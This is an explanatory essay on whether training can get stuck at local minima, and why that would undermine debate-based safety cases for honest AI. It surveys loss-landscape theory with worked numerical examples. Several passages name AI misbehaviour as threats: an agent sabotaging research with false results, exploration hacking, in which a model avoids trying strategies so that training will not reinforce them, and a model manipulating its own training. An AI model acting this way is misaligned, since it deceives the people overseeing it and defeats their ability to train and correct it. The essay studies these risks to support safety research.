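# Local minima as an obstacle to training AI systems toward a desired equilibrium

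## Why it matters whether training reaches the intended equilibrium

Training an AI system means adjusting a model's many numerical weights in small steps, each of which should slightly improve its score on some task. Training can get stuck at a local minimum, where no small step helps even though a very different setting of the weights would score far higher. In most applications of machine learning, this only makes the system perform somewhat worse. The consequences could be more serious in one branch of AI safety, where researchers propose to make AI systems honest by training them in a game whose best play is honest. Their theorems apply to systems that play the game optimally or nearly so, and do not cover a system stuck at a local minimum where it plays worse than that.

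*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what depends on training reaching the intended equilibrium. All four researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The practice comes from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases or something similar. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It described full safety cases as an aspirational "north star".

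A sketch is a safety case with many pieces still missing. Its details are hypothetical, and it is used to find out which missing pieces matter most. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, finds limitations in how the alignment field writes these sketches and wants the field to borrow from the established discipline of safety assurance. But the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is unusually useful for the question of local minima. Earlier sketches for AI relied on tests of the finished system, whereas theirs centres on a theory of training, so they had to write down what training must achieve.

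### How debate is meant to produce honesty

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the training game to address a problem with human feedback, which is that people cannot reward right answers if they cannot tell which answers are right. In this zero-sum game, two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can decide on that last point without considering every argument about the two places.

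Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an agent does best by telling the truth, and training agents to win also trains them to be honest.

"AI safety via debate" proves that a debate between perfect players, before a judge with modest computing power, can settle any question in PSPACE, the very large class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. In the paper's experiment, a judge network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels was right 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels. The debaters were not trained. A search program kept their play close to optimal by simulating 10,000 continuations before each move. The experiment is evidence that strong play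 favours the honest side, but it didn't test whether training would find strong play.

Irving and colleagues treated those two matters separately. As evidence that training could work, they pointed to programs that had mastered Go and chess by playing against themselves, but they knew of no theory explaining why such self-play should converge stably to optimal play.

The sketch is based on a newer version of the game, prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator assigns them probabilities. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed it so that a dishonest debater cannot win by hiding a flaw where neither side can find it. They count a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads to correct answers on almost all questions. An equilibrium is, roughly, a state in which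 no player can gain by changing its play. So here too, the promise of honesty applies only once the players have reached equilibrium.

### The argument about training

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours, sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The danger is sabotage, for example false results. To argue that the arrangement is safe, the company has to defend four claims:

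1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium of the game.
2. At any such equilibrium the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps that fraction from growing.
4. Errors that rare cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and that effective sabotage needs 50 bad ones. If training reached the intended equilibrium and the error rate is one in a thousand, the company should expect about ten bad actions, well short of 50. If training stopped at a poorer point, with an error rate of one in a hundred, it should expect about a hundred. The company can't count on these errors being harmless accidents, because Buhl and colleagues deliberately make the worst-case assumption that a hostile agent chose each one. Continued training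 is a weak remedy because it uses the same reward and method as before, so a run stuck at a poorer point may well stay there unless new questions happen to move it.

Buhl and colleagues divide a company's argument that training has reached the equilibrium into three steps. First, there must be policies at the equilibrium that can run on a realistic amount of computing. Second, training must have converged to a local equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by making a small change to its weights. Third, that local equilibrium must be approximately global, meaning that neither debater could gain more than a little, even from a drastic change.

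The equilibrium is over weights, or the policies they determine, and not over the moves of a single debate. A policy specifies what a model will do in every debate it might enter, and the model's score is its average over all of them. Training cannot correct one bad reply in isolation, since the weights behind that reply also shape thousands of others. A change that would improve debates about software may worsen debates about statistics, and if the losses outweigh the gains, training will not make the change, so a run can get stuck.

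The evidence for the three steps is very uneven. For the first, Buhl and colleagues want a mathematical proof that efficient policies exist, with the estimator needing only a polynomial factor more computation than the prover. That standard is demanding, but theorists can work on it without training anything because it concerns the game itself. For convergence to a local equilibrium, they propose checking that the returns from further training are diminishing and that the outputs look at least roughly reasonable. A company can check both on any run, but neither is strong evidence. Returns also diminish in a run that is merely slow, and people have trouble judging the outputs of a superhuman system, which is the reason for using debate.

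The step from local to global matters most and has the least support. Buhl and colleagues first consider whether training could find the equilibrium in reasonable time. They offer what they call weak evidence that it could, which is that computers can quickly solve games with a leader and a follower when the game is small enough to write out as a table of strategies. Debate is too large for such a table. Even a policy that only chose between two replies in each of 100 situations would be one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies, about 10³⁰, and each would need its own row. They also see a reason to expect slow progress, because a model may know something through trained intuition that could take an enormous tree of subclaims to argue step by step.

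Buhl and colleagues then consider what could go wrong even if the search is feasible. They mainly suspect exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies so that training will not reinforce them, but they call this choice "mostly a hunch" and leave the box for supporting evidence blank. They also list the possibility that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, hits a local minimum and never reaches the equilibrium. In safety-case notation this is a defeater, a claim that would undermine the argument if true. They say they currently have no good evidence against it, but that fields such as learning theory, the mathematical study of when and how fast algorithms learn, might supply some. They set aside one further defeater, that a model uses knowledge of how its training works to manipulate that training, because they think a slightly superhuman system probably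 could not do it.

A company could get the first two steps right and still end up with a dishonest system. The prover might learn to give answers that merely sound right, and the estimator might learn to trust them. If the estimator became slightly more sceptical, it would lose more reward on true claims than it gained on false ones. If the prover became slightly more honest, its honest arguments would at first be clumsy and earn less reward. So neither changes, although a skilled honest prover would beat them both. The theorems do not rule out such a pair, because it is not at an approximate global equilibrium. Whether real training produces such pairs is an empirical question. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), the first end-to-end trial, found that equilibrium incentives "do not reliably translate into learnable equilibria".

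This gap affects more than one protocol. In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team describes a programme built on "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a process will yield a system with some desired property if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. Any such proof about a game also needs an argument that training has reached equilibrium when it converges. The team writes that we know from learning theory when training can get near the optimum, "but only if everything is convex".

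### Minima and equilibria, with an example

To see what convexity has to do with it, some definitions are necessary. The loss is the number that training tries to make small. In reinforcement learning the corresponding number is reward, which training tries to make large, and a change of sign turns one into the other. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

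new w = old w − η × gradient of the loss at old w

Here w stands for the weights and η is the step size, a small positive number. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but estimates the gradient from a sample of the data.

A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops changing them. It can be a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A local minimum is bad if some distant setting is clearly better. A critical point can also be a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, like the height of the ground at a mountain pass. A plateau is a long stretch of training with almost no improvement, whatever the cause.

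A model with a single weight is enough to show a bad local minimum. Let the loss be

L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w

The graph has two valleys separated by a hump, and the 0.3w term makes the left valley deeper. The gradient is 4w³ − 4w + 0.3. At a starting point of w = 0.5, the loss is 0.71 and the gradient is −1.2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.62, then to 0.74, 0.85 and 0.91, and settles near w = 0.96 with a loss of 0.29. The best point is near w = −1.04, where the loss is −0.31. To get there, the weight would have to cross the hump near w = 0.08, where the loss is 1.01. Gradient descent doesn't cross it because every small step from 0.96 toward the hump increases the loss.

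If the run had started at w = 0, left of the hump, it would have ended in the deeper valley. The end point depends on the starting point, and the final gradient can't be used to distinguish the two outcomes because it is zero in both valleys. Large networks also vary from run to run. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems for outside scientists, notes that runs with identical architectures can reach qualitatively different solutions, with some models memorising their data and others generalising from it. It also lists as an open question whether learning theory can detect that a model is at a local minimum.

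A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex loss, such as a bowl, is also a global one. The two-valley loss and the losses of deep networks are not convex, but that alone does not prove that bad minima exist. Without the tilt, the two-valley loss becomes (w² − 1)², which still has two valleys and a hump, but both valleys have a loss of exactly zero, so it makes no difference which one the run ends in. Convexity is therefore sufficient but not necessary to rule out bad minima, and the team's remark about learning theory is too bleak if taken literally. Much of the dispute about large networks is about whether their losses resemble the tilted curve or the untilted one.

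In a game, each player has its own score, which depends on what the others do. A player's best response is the policy that earns it the highest score against a fixed opponent. In a local equilibrium, no player can improve its score by making a small change to its own weights while the others stay as they are. In an approximate global equilibrium, no player can improve its score by more than a small amount ε, however large the change. The single-weight example can be treated as a game with one player whose score is −L(w). The point w = 0.96 is then a local equilibrium, but moving to w = −1.04 would raise the player's score by 0.60, so the point is an approximate global equilibrium only if ε is at least 0.60.

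Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first and the other, the follower, plays a best response to it. In prover-estimator debate, the prover leads. The leader's strategy must be the best available given how the follower will respond, and the follower must have a good response to every strategy the leader could have chosen, not just the one it chose. The approximate form of the definition allows either player to fall short of its best by a small amount. A training run seldom covers more than a small fraction of the strategies the leader could have chosen.

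### Why a run may stop short

People often blame poor training results on "getting stuck in a local minimum." The phrase covers at least four conditions with different causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

The case of w = 0.96 is the true bad local minimum. Every small change to the weights increases the loss, so more training of the same kind wastes money. Only something that moves the weights a long way can help, such as a fresh start elsewhere or a very noisy step.

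On a plateau, by contrast, a downhill route exists, but the run has not got far along it. If the example starts at w = 0.075, just left of the top of the hump, the first step moves the weight by less than 0.0002, and an observer would think the run had finished. Yet it reaches the better valley after about 25 steps. This delay is trivial with one weight, but on a hard enough problem it could outlast any training budget. For the safety case, a run that is too slow to reach the equilibrium within its budget is as bad as one that would never reach it.

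Training can go on without ever settling only because each agent keeps changing the problem the other faces. Irving and colleagues describe how this might happen in debate. Both agents learn to be honest and to expose lies. Once neither lies, they forget how to expose lies, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. The agents are not stuck at a local minimum or on a plateau, because they never stop changing. The cycle may also be hard to detect, since two evenly matched agents each win about half their debates whether they are improving, cycling or standing still. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes breaks such cycles, though Irving and colleagues warn that it is not guaranteed to.

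Training can also miss a good strategy because the model never tries it. Reinforcement learning estimates its gradient from what the model does, so a strategy that never occurs contributes nothing to the estimate, however high its reward would be. If a model would use some excellent argument once in a billion debates, and training lasts ten million debates, the chance that the argument never appears is about 99%. The weights may not be at a local minimum of the true loss, since the exact gradient might point very weakly towards the better strategy. There is no sharp line between this case and a plateau, because a very small gradient also makes training slow. But the remedy is different, because someone has to get the model to try the argument, which is harder if the model is avoiding it on purpose.

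Researchers disagree about which of these conditions is most worrying, and their views fall roughly into five groups. The most optimistic view is that large networks have no local minima bad enough to matter. Some theorists disagree, holding that bad local minima survive even in wide networks. A third group thinks the real obstacles are problems that are hard for any algorithm and regions of the loss so flat that training is very slow, which would make the debate about minima misplaced. Researchers who study games argue that results about a single loss miss the point, because training in games can also reach the wrong equilibrium or cycle endlessly. The fifth view, which Buhl and colleagues hold as a hunch, is that the main danger lies in strategies that training never tries.

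## The view that large networks have no local minima worth fearing

The fear of local minima dates from a time when neural networks were small. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the total. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, recall that the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s trained unreliably. Their reputation for unreliability helped push researchers towards methods with convex losses. In 1992 Blum and Rivest showed that training a very simple network is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method for it is known. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, counts such worries among the main reasons the field shrank.

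Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 neurons per layer, to recognise shrunken images of handwritten digits. Each run started from different random weights. The narrow networks often ended at poor solutions, but the spread of final losses shrank as the width grew. This is good evidence that wide networks reach about the same loss wherever they start. It is weaker evidence that no solution has a much lower loss, since all 1,000 runs could have missed the same better solution.

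In its strict form, the optimistic view holds that every local minimum of a large network's loss is global. In a looser form, local minima much worse than the global minimum may exist, but training almost never reaches them. The looser form would be enough for the safety case of Buhl and colleagues, which requires only an approximate global equilibrium.

### Linear networks

Theorists have proved the strict form for linear networks. These leave out the fixed function, so each layer just multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. A deep linear network can compute nothing that a single matrix could not, but its loss is still not convex, because the weights of different layers multiply one another. The smallest example has two weights, whose product should equal 1:

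L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2

The loss is not convex, because it is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1/2 at their midpoint, the origin. Its gradient has components (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ and (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁. Both are zero only at the origin and at points where w₁w₂ = 1, which are global minima.

Setting both weights to t gives a loss of 1/2 − t² + t⁴/2, which falls as t moves away from zero. Setting w₁ = t and w₂ = −t gives 1/2 + t² + t⁴/2, which rises. The curvatures per unit of distance in these two directions are −1 and +1, so the origin is a saddle point, and this loss has no bad local minimum.

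Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum is global for linear networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and squared loss, under some conditions on the data and the layer sizes. They conjectured the same for deeper networks. Kawaguchi proved it in 2016 for any depth and any widths, provided that the output has no more dimensions than the input and the data satisfy two technical conditions that real data usually meet. Under these conditions, every critical point that is not a global minimum is a saddle.

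In networks with two or more hidden layers, however, some saddles have no downward curvature. For example, every second derivative of the loss (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)²/2 is zero at the origin, although the loss falls when all three weights grow together. Theorists who regard flat regions as the real obstacle worry most about these degenerate saddles.

*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extended the result from squared loss to any convex differentiable loss, given wide enough hidden layers. Recent work covers weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is now standard in training. In *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) prove that for almost every target, the weight matrices of a linear network with weight decay have the same product at every global minimum. They also describe 2025 results by Chen and colleagues that give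 exact conditions for a critical point to be a global minimum, a local minimum that is not global, or a saddle.

The merely local kind does occur. Consider the three-weight loss with a penalty:

(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² + (λ/3)(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

With λ = 0.1, the loss is 1 at the origin and 0.1 at (1, 1, 1). But every small step away from the origin raises the loss, because the penalty grows with the square of the step and the improvement in fit grows with its cube, which is smaller for small steps. Weight decay has turned the saddle into a bad local minimum. The region where gradient descent gets stuck is tiny, though, and if the three weights start equal and above about 0.03, gradient descent escapes.

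### The argument from high dimensions

For nonlinear networks, the looser form of the view first drew support from an argument about random functions. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) took it from statistical physics in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. At a critical point of a function of N variables, the surface can curve up or down in each of N directions, and the point is a local minimum only if the surface curves up in all of them. If up and down were equally likely in each direction, independently of the others, a critical point of a function of 100 weights would have about a one in 10³⁰ chance of being a local minimum.

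The directions are not really independent, and the loss matters too. For random functions of a standard type, the physicists Bray and Dean had calculated that the share of downward directions at a critical point rises with the loss. Critical points with a loss near the minimum curve upwards in almost every direction, and local minima with a high loss are exponentially rare. Dauphin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small networks trained on shrunken images, and found that critical points with a higher loss did have more downward directions. They also warned that the plateaus around saddles can slow training so much that it seems to have hit a local minimum.

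Choromanska and colleagues tried to connect results about random functions to neural networks. They showed that, under certain assumptions, the loss of a large network has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a physics model of a disordered magnet. Known results about spin glasses then imply that the local minima lie mostly in a band just above the global minimum, and that the number outside the band shrinks exponentially as the network grows.

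Choromanska and colleagues relied on severe assumptions. An input reaches a network's output by many routes, and they treated each route as though it carried its own independent random input. They also assumed that whether a route is active does not depend on the input. Kawaguchi pointed out that their full set of assumptions removes the training targets from the loss. The landscape is then the same whatever the network is supposed to learn, so it cannot explain why some tasks are easy and others are not. Kawaguchi dropped most of the assumptions but kept the one about active routes, and conceded that it was also unrealistic.

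Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked other theorists to remove them. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the calculation to more kinds of neuron and found both strengths and weaknesses in the spin-glass model. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), researchers had by then shifted from deriving explicit links between neural networks and spin glasses to using spin glasses as a convenient setting for testing gradient descent. The spin-glass argument is still a good reason to expect many saddle points, but nobody has proved it for realistic networks.

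### Getting away from a saddle

Saddles are harmless only if training leaves them reasonably fast. In the two-weight example, with a step size of 0.1, a run near the origin gets about 10% further from it along the downward diagonal at every step. Starting from (0.1, 0.1), both weights pass 0.99 after 42 steps, and starting a hundred times closer to the origin adds only about 50 steps.

The exceptions are starting points exactly on the other diagonal, such as (0.5, −0.5), from which gradient descent goes straight to the saddle and stays there. A sideways push of one millionth is enough to free it, since the push grows to full size within about 145 steps. The noise that sampling adds to SGD's steps helps for the same reason, because the saddle amplifies any noise in the direction where it curves downward.

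Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, summarise theorems showing that gradient descent with added noise finds a global minimum in polynomial time if a smooth loss has no bad local minima and every saddle has a direction of downward curvature. These theorems require suitable noise, which SGD does not always supply. In the two-weight example, on the line w₁ = −w₂, the gradient from every data point lies along the line, so sampling alone would never push the run off it. A random start almost never lands on such a line, though, and ordinary saddles are a minor problem in practice. However, the polynomial-time guarantees do not extend to degenerate saddles, as Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) note in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*.

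### Wide networks whose weights barely move

A description of the loss landscape isn't enough to predict where gradient descent will go. In 2018 theorists found two ways to analyze the path of training directly, both of which require very wide networks.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, tracked the network's outputs instead of its weights. Squared error is a convex function of the outputs, even though it is not a convex function of the weights. Du and colleagues worked this idea into a proof for networks of finite width. Their network has one hidden layer of m neurons, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative and the total itself otherwise. The network adds up the neurons' outputs, with random signs, and divides by √m. Let u be the list of its outputs on the n training examples, and y the list of targets. If the steps are very small,

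du/dt = H(y − u)

Here H is an n × n matrix, the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two examples measures how much a step that corrects the network's output on one example also shifts its output on the other. If H stayed fixed and its smallest eigenvalue were some positive number λ₀, the error y − u would shrink at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t), and no local minimum could stop it.

The rest of the proof shows that H stays nearly fixed. At a random start, each entry of H is an average over m neurons, so in a wide network H is close to a known limit. The smallest eigenvalue of that limit is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel. During training, each neuron needs to move by only about 1/√m, because the small shifts of m neurons add up to a large change in the output. With a million neurons, that is on the order of a thousandth. Few neurons therefore switch on or off, H hardly changes,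 and the error keeps shrinking. Because the error shrinks so fast, the weights stop moving before they have gone far.

Jacot and colleagues proved that the neural tangent kernel stays constant during training as the width goes to infinity. Their result holds for networks of any depth with Gaussian starting weights and outputs scaled by one over the square root of the width.

The proof by Du and colleagues requires a width that grows with the sixth power of the number of examples, which is roughly 10¹⁸ neurons for a thousand examples, before other factors. Later proofs need far less. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) describes one that needs only more weights than the square of the number of examples, and another, for two-layer networks with a different loss, whose required width grows only polylogarithmically. Even so, *Label-NTK Alignments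 and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) notes that most theories of this kind still assume a very large width. If each of ten trillion tokens of text counted as an example, a model would need 10²⁶ weights to satisfy the square rule, a hundred trillion times as many as a trillion-weight model has.

A deeper problem than width is that these proofs depend on the weights hardly moving during training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that almost any model will train this way if its output starts near zero and is scaled up enough. The model then behaves like a linear approximation to itself around its starting point. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, observes that networks in this regime learn no meaningful features, which means that their internal representations stay much as they were at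 the random start. Frontier models are useful largely because they do learn features, so these proofs are about a different kind of training.

### Wide networks as a moving crowd of neurons

In *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, Chizat and Bach (2018) study networks in the mean-field regime. The network sums the outputs of its m neurons and divides by m rather than √m, so each neuron has to move a good deal to change the result. They treat each neuron as a particle whose position is given by its weights. As m grows, the particles form a smooth distribution, and training moves this distribution.

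The loss is convex in the distribution of neurons, because averaging two distributions also averages their outputs. But gradient descent can only move existing neurons, not create new ones. It might therefore stop at an arrangement where no small move of a neuron lowers the loss, although adding a neuron elsewhere would. Chizat and Bach avoid this through their choice of starting weights. In the main version of the proof, the initial neurons cover every direction on a sphere, and continuous movement can't open a gap. There is therefore already a neuron near any place where an extra one would help. That neuron's contribution then grows, which moves the network away from the poor arrangement.

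According to the theorem, if training settles, it settles at a global minimum. The theorem does not rule out that training never settles, and it gives no width or training time that would be enough. In a small test with targets generated by a network of 4 neurons, a network of 5 neurons failed to learn them, but networks of 10 and 100 succeeded, so the width needed in practice may be modest.

*Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) describes a mean-field guarantee for two-layer networks, which are far shallower than a frontier model. It also offers a guarantee at finite width, but for a more elaborate method than plain gradient descent. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, say that the theory still gives little guidance on how wide a network needs to be. In their simulations, a few spare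 neurons made the global minimum much easier to reach, although some bad minima remained.

Wang has come closest to a realistic architecture. The theorem covers multi-layer transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and does not require the weights to stay near their start. For almost all starting weights, gradient descent converges to the neighbourhood of a critical point. The proof uses an inequality that holds at every step:

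loss ≤ N × (size of the gradient)² / 2μ

N is the number of examples, and μ is a positive number that measures how freely the network can adjust its outputs on all the examples at once. A small gradient therefore implies a small loss unless μ is tiny. With a thousand examples and a gradient of size 0.01, the loss is at most 0.05 if μ is 1, but if μ is 0.0001 the bound is 500, which is too large to be useful.

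Wang also proves that every critical point outside a set of weights with zero volume is a global minimum. This does not rule out isolated bad minima, because a single point has zero volume. A training run can approach such a minimum from a large surrounding region without ever landing on it exactly, and μ would shrink towards zero as the run got closer. The width condition is also demanding, since one block of the transformer must have more neurons than the number of examples times the output dimension. For a million examples with a thousand output numbers each, that means more than a billion neurons.

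### Paths between solutions

Experiments also supported this view. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues connected separately trained networks with curves through weight space along which the loss stayed roughly constant. This property, known as mode connectivity, conflicts with the picture of a landscape of separate valleys, where every route between two solutions crosses a ridge.

The two-weight example shows how extra neurons could produce such paths. The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on separate curves, and any path between them passes through a point where the loss is 1/2. Adding a second hidden neuron with weights v₁ and v₂ changes the condition for zero loss to w₁w₂ + v₁v₂ = 1. Setting w₁ = w₂ = cos θ and v₁ = v₂ = sin θ meets this condition for every θ, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. As θ goes from 0 to 180 degrees, the first neuron's weights move from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) while the loss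 stays at zero. Kamber and Parhi cite a general result of this kind from 2021, by Simsek and colleagues, that one extra neuron per layer is enough to join separate global minima that differ only by a symmetry of the network.

Mode connectivity does not rule out bad minima, because it concerns only solutions that training has already found. These could all be equally mediocre, with level paths between them, while a much better solution exists elsewhere. A stronger argument would be a proof that from every poor setting of the weights, some path leads to a lower loss without first going up. Furman and colleagues report that theorists have such proofs for many types of network, but only under extreme overparameterisation, meaning far more weights than are needed to fit the data.

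### From one loss to a game

All these results concern a single loss that does not change during training. If they carried over to debate, each debater's loss would have no bad local minima when the other debater was held fixed. A debater that could gain from a drastic change could then also gain from some small one, so any local equilibrium would be global. This would justify the step from local to global equilibrium, for which Buhl and colleagues have the least evidence.

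The absence of bad local minima in large networks would not show that training reaches a local equilibrium, because the prover's loss changes every time the estimator learns something. The kernel described by Jacot and colleagues stays constant even when the training signal comes from another network, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to fool another. But their argument for convergence to a global minimum requires a convex cost that stays fixed during training.

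No one has shown that a debater's loss is free of bad local minima, either. The proofs for wide networks mostly concern fitting known targets on a fixed set of examples. A debater has no target reply to copy, and the debates it learns from change as both players' policies change.

The Stackelberg equilibrium in prover-estimator debate requires more than a pair of best responses. It also depends on how the estimator would respond to strategies the prover has not chosen, which the prover's loss against the current estimator does not include. So even a prover at the global minimum of that loss could be some way from the equilibrium that the honesty theorem requires.

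## The view that bad local minima survive in wide networks

The strict form of the optimistic view, that every local minimum is global, is false for nonlinear networks. Theorists have constructed counterexamples, many of which work at any width. These prove that bad local minima exist, but not that training ever reaches them, and far fewer researchers have measured how often it does.

The simplest trap is a dead neuron. Many of the counterexamples use the neurons that Du and colleagues studied, called ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on a positive total and output zero otherwise. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, mention the smallest case, a single weight w with the loss

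(1 − ReLU(w))²

The best weight is 1, where the loss is zero. At every negative weight, the neuron outputs zero, so the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero. A run that starts at w = −0.5, for example, never moves. No small change to a negative weight lowers the loss, so every negative weight is a bad local minimum.

A wider network adds up m such neurons, each with its own weight, and is trained to output a total of 1. It has a bad minimum at every width, because training still gets stuck if all m weights are negative. But if even one weight starts out positive, gradient descent with small steps adjusts the active neurons until they add up to 1. If each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, the chance that all of them start negative is 50% with one neuron, about 0.1% with ten, and less than one in 10³⁰ with a hundred. So even if bad minima provably exist at every width, training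 may almost never reach one.

### Proofs that the traps exist

Dead neurons are an extreme case of a more general mechanism. Many neurons respond linearly over part of their input range, and a network whose neurons all operate in such a range can compute only linear functions.

Two ReLU neurons can exactly fit three data points at x = −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. But if both neurons have a large enough bias (a constant added to the neuron's weighted input), both are active on all three points and the output is a straight line in x. The best straight line is the constant 2/3, with a mean squared error of 0.22. Any small change to the weights leaves both neurons active, so the output is still a straight line and fits no better. Improving the fit requires a change large enough to switch a neuron off on part of the data.

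Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2019), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, proved that ReLU-like networks with one hidden layer have infinitely many bad local minima on almost all practical datasets. Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, extended the result to fully connected networks of any depth with a single output and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. Their theorem covers every continuous activation function (the fixed function each neuron applies) that has a sloping straight segment and is not a polynomial. It requires a target that no straight-line function fits exactly, which is true of almost any real task. In a network with ten inputs and a million weights, the bad minima form a set with at least 999,989 dimensions.

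The hard part of such proofs is showing that a better solution exists elsewhere. Earlier theorists built one by hand, which worked only for simple networks. Christof and Kowalczyk instead used the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function. The bad minima are thus a by-product of the flexibility that makes nonlinear networks useful. Kawaguchi's theorem for linear networks doesn't conflict with this, since linear networks are the one case in which the activation function is straight everywhere. Even so, a set of bad minima with 999,989 dimensions has zero volume in a million-dimensional space, and Christof and Kowalczyk's theorem gives no estimate of how many starting points lead to it.

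Bad local minima can also occur with smooth activation functions, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, and not only with those made of straight segments. Ding and colleagues initially conjectured something close to the opposite. They proved their conjecture for one training example and then for two, but the proof failed at three, and that failure led them to a counterexample. The counterexample also refuted a classic published theorem that a sigmoid network with one hidden layer and at least as many neurons as examples has no bad minima.

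Ding and colleagues' main theorem covers nearly all smooth activation functions and networks of any depth and width, provided the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. For almost any set of input data, there are targets that give the network a bad local minimum. The number of examples must exceed roughly half the square of the number of inputs, so a network with 1,000 inputs needs more than 501,500 examples. More seriously, the theorem only guarantees such targets within a set of zero volume, and targets with random noise would almost never fall in that set. Ding and colleagues removed this restriction only for sigmoid networks with one input and one hidden layer.

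The abstract of the journal version, *Suboptimal Local Minima Exist for Wide Neural Networks* (2022), calls such minima "common for wide neural nets". That fairly describes the range of networks that have them, but it is not a claim about the share of training runs that end in one. In the 2019 version, Ding and colleagues wrote that wide networks need not be hard to train, but that the absence of bad minima may not be what makes them easy to train.

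### Why existence is not attraction

Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, distinguish traps with an exit from traps without one. They call a connected region of local minima attracting if every path that starts near it, never goes up and descends as far as it can ends in the region. A region is non-attracting if, arbitrarily close to it, there are points from which some path never goes up and yet ends lower. They illustrate this with the function

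f(x, y) = x²(1 − y²)

On the line x = 0 the function is zero everywhere. Between y = −1 and y = 1, each point on the line is a local minimum, because the function is positive on both sides of the line. Beyond y = 1 the function is negative on both sides. A walker could therefore follow the line past y = 1 without climbing and then go down.

Petzka and Sminchisescu prove that, for a class of very wide networks, every bad minimum belongs to a non-attracting region, so none is enclosed on all sides by higher loss. These networks have sigmoid-like activation functions, one layer with at least as many neurons as there are training examples, and no later layer wider than the one before it.

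Gradient descent can still get stuck, because it takes the steepest route, which may not lead to the exit. In the example, a run from (0.5, 0.5) with small steps settles near (0, 0.6), on the flat segment. The noise in SGD may eventually carry it past y = 1. Petzka and Sminchisescu expect this to happen given unlimited time and enough exploration, but training time is limited. They also conclude that nobody can prove from the shape of the loss alone that gradient descent always finds the global minimum of a fully connected deep network. A proof has to use something about the starting weights, the noise or the data. So in the safety case of Buhl and colleagues, a debater's width can't by itself justify the step from a local to a global equilibrium.

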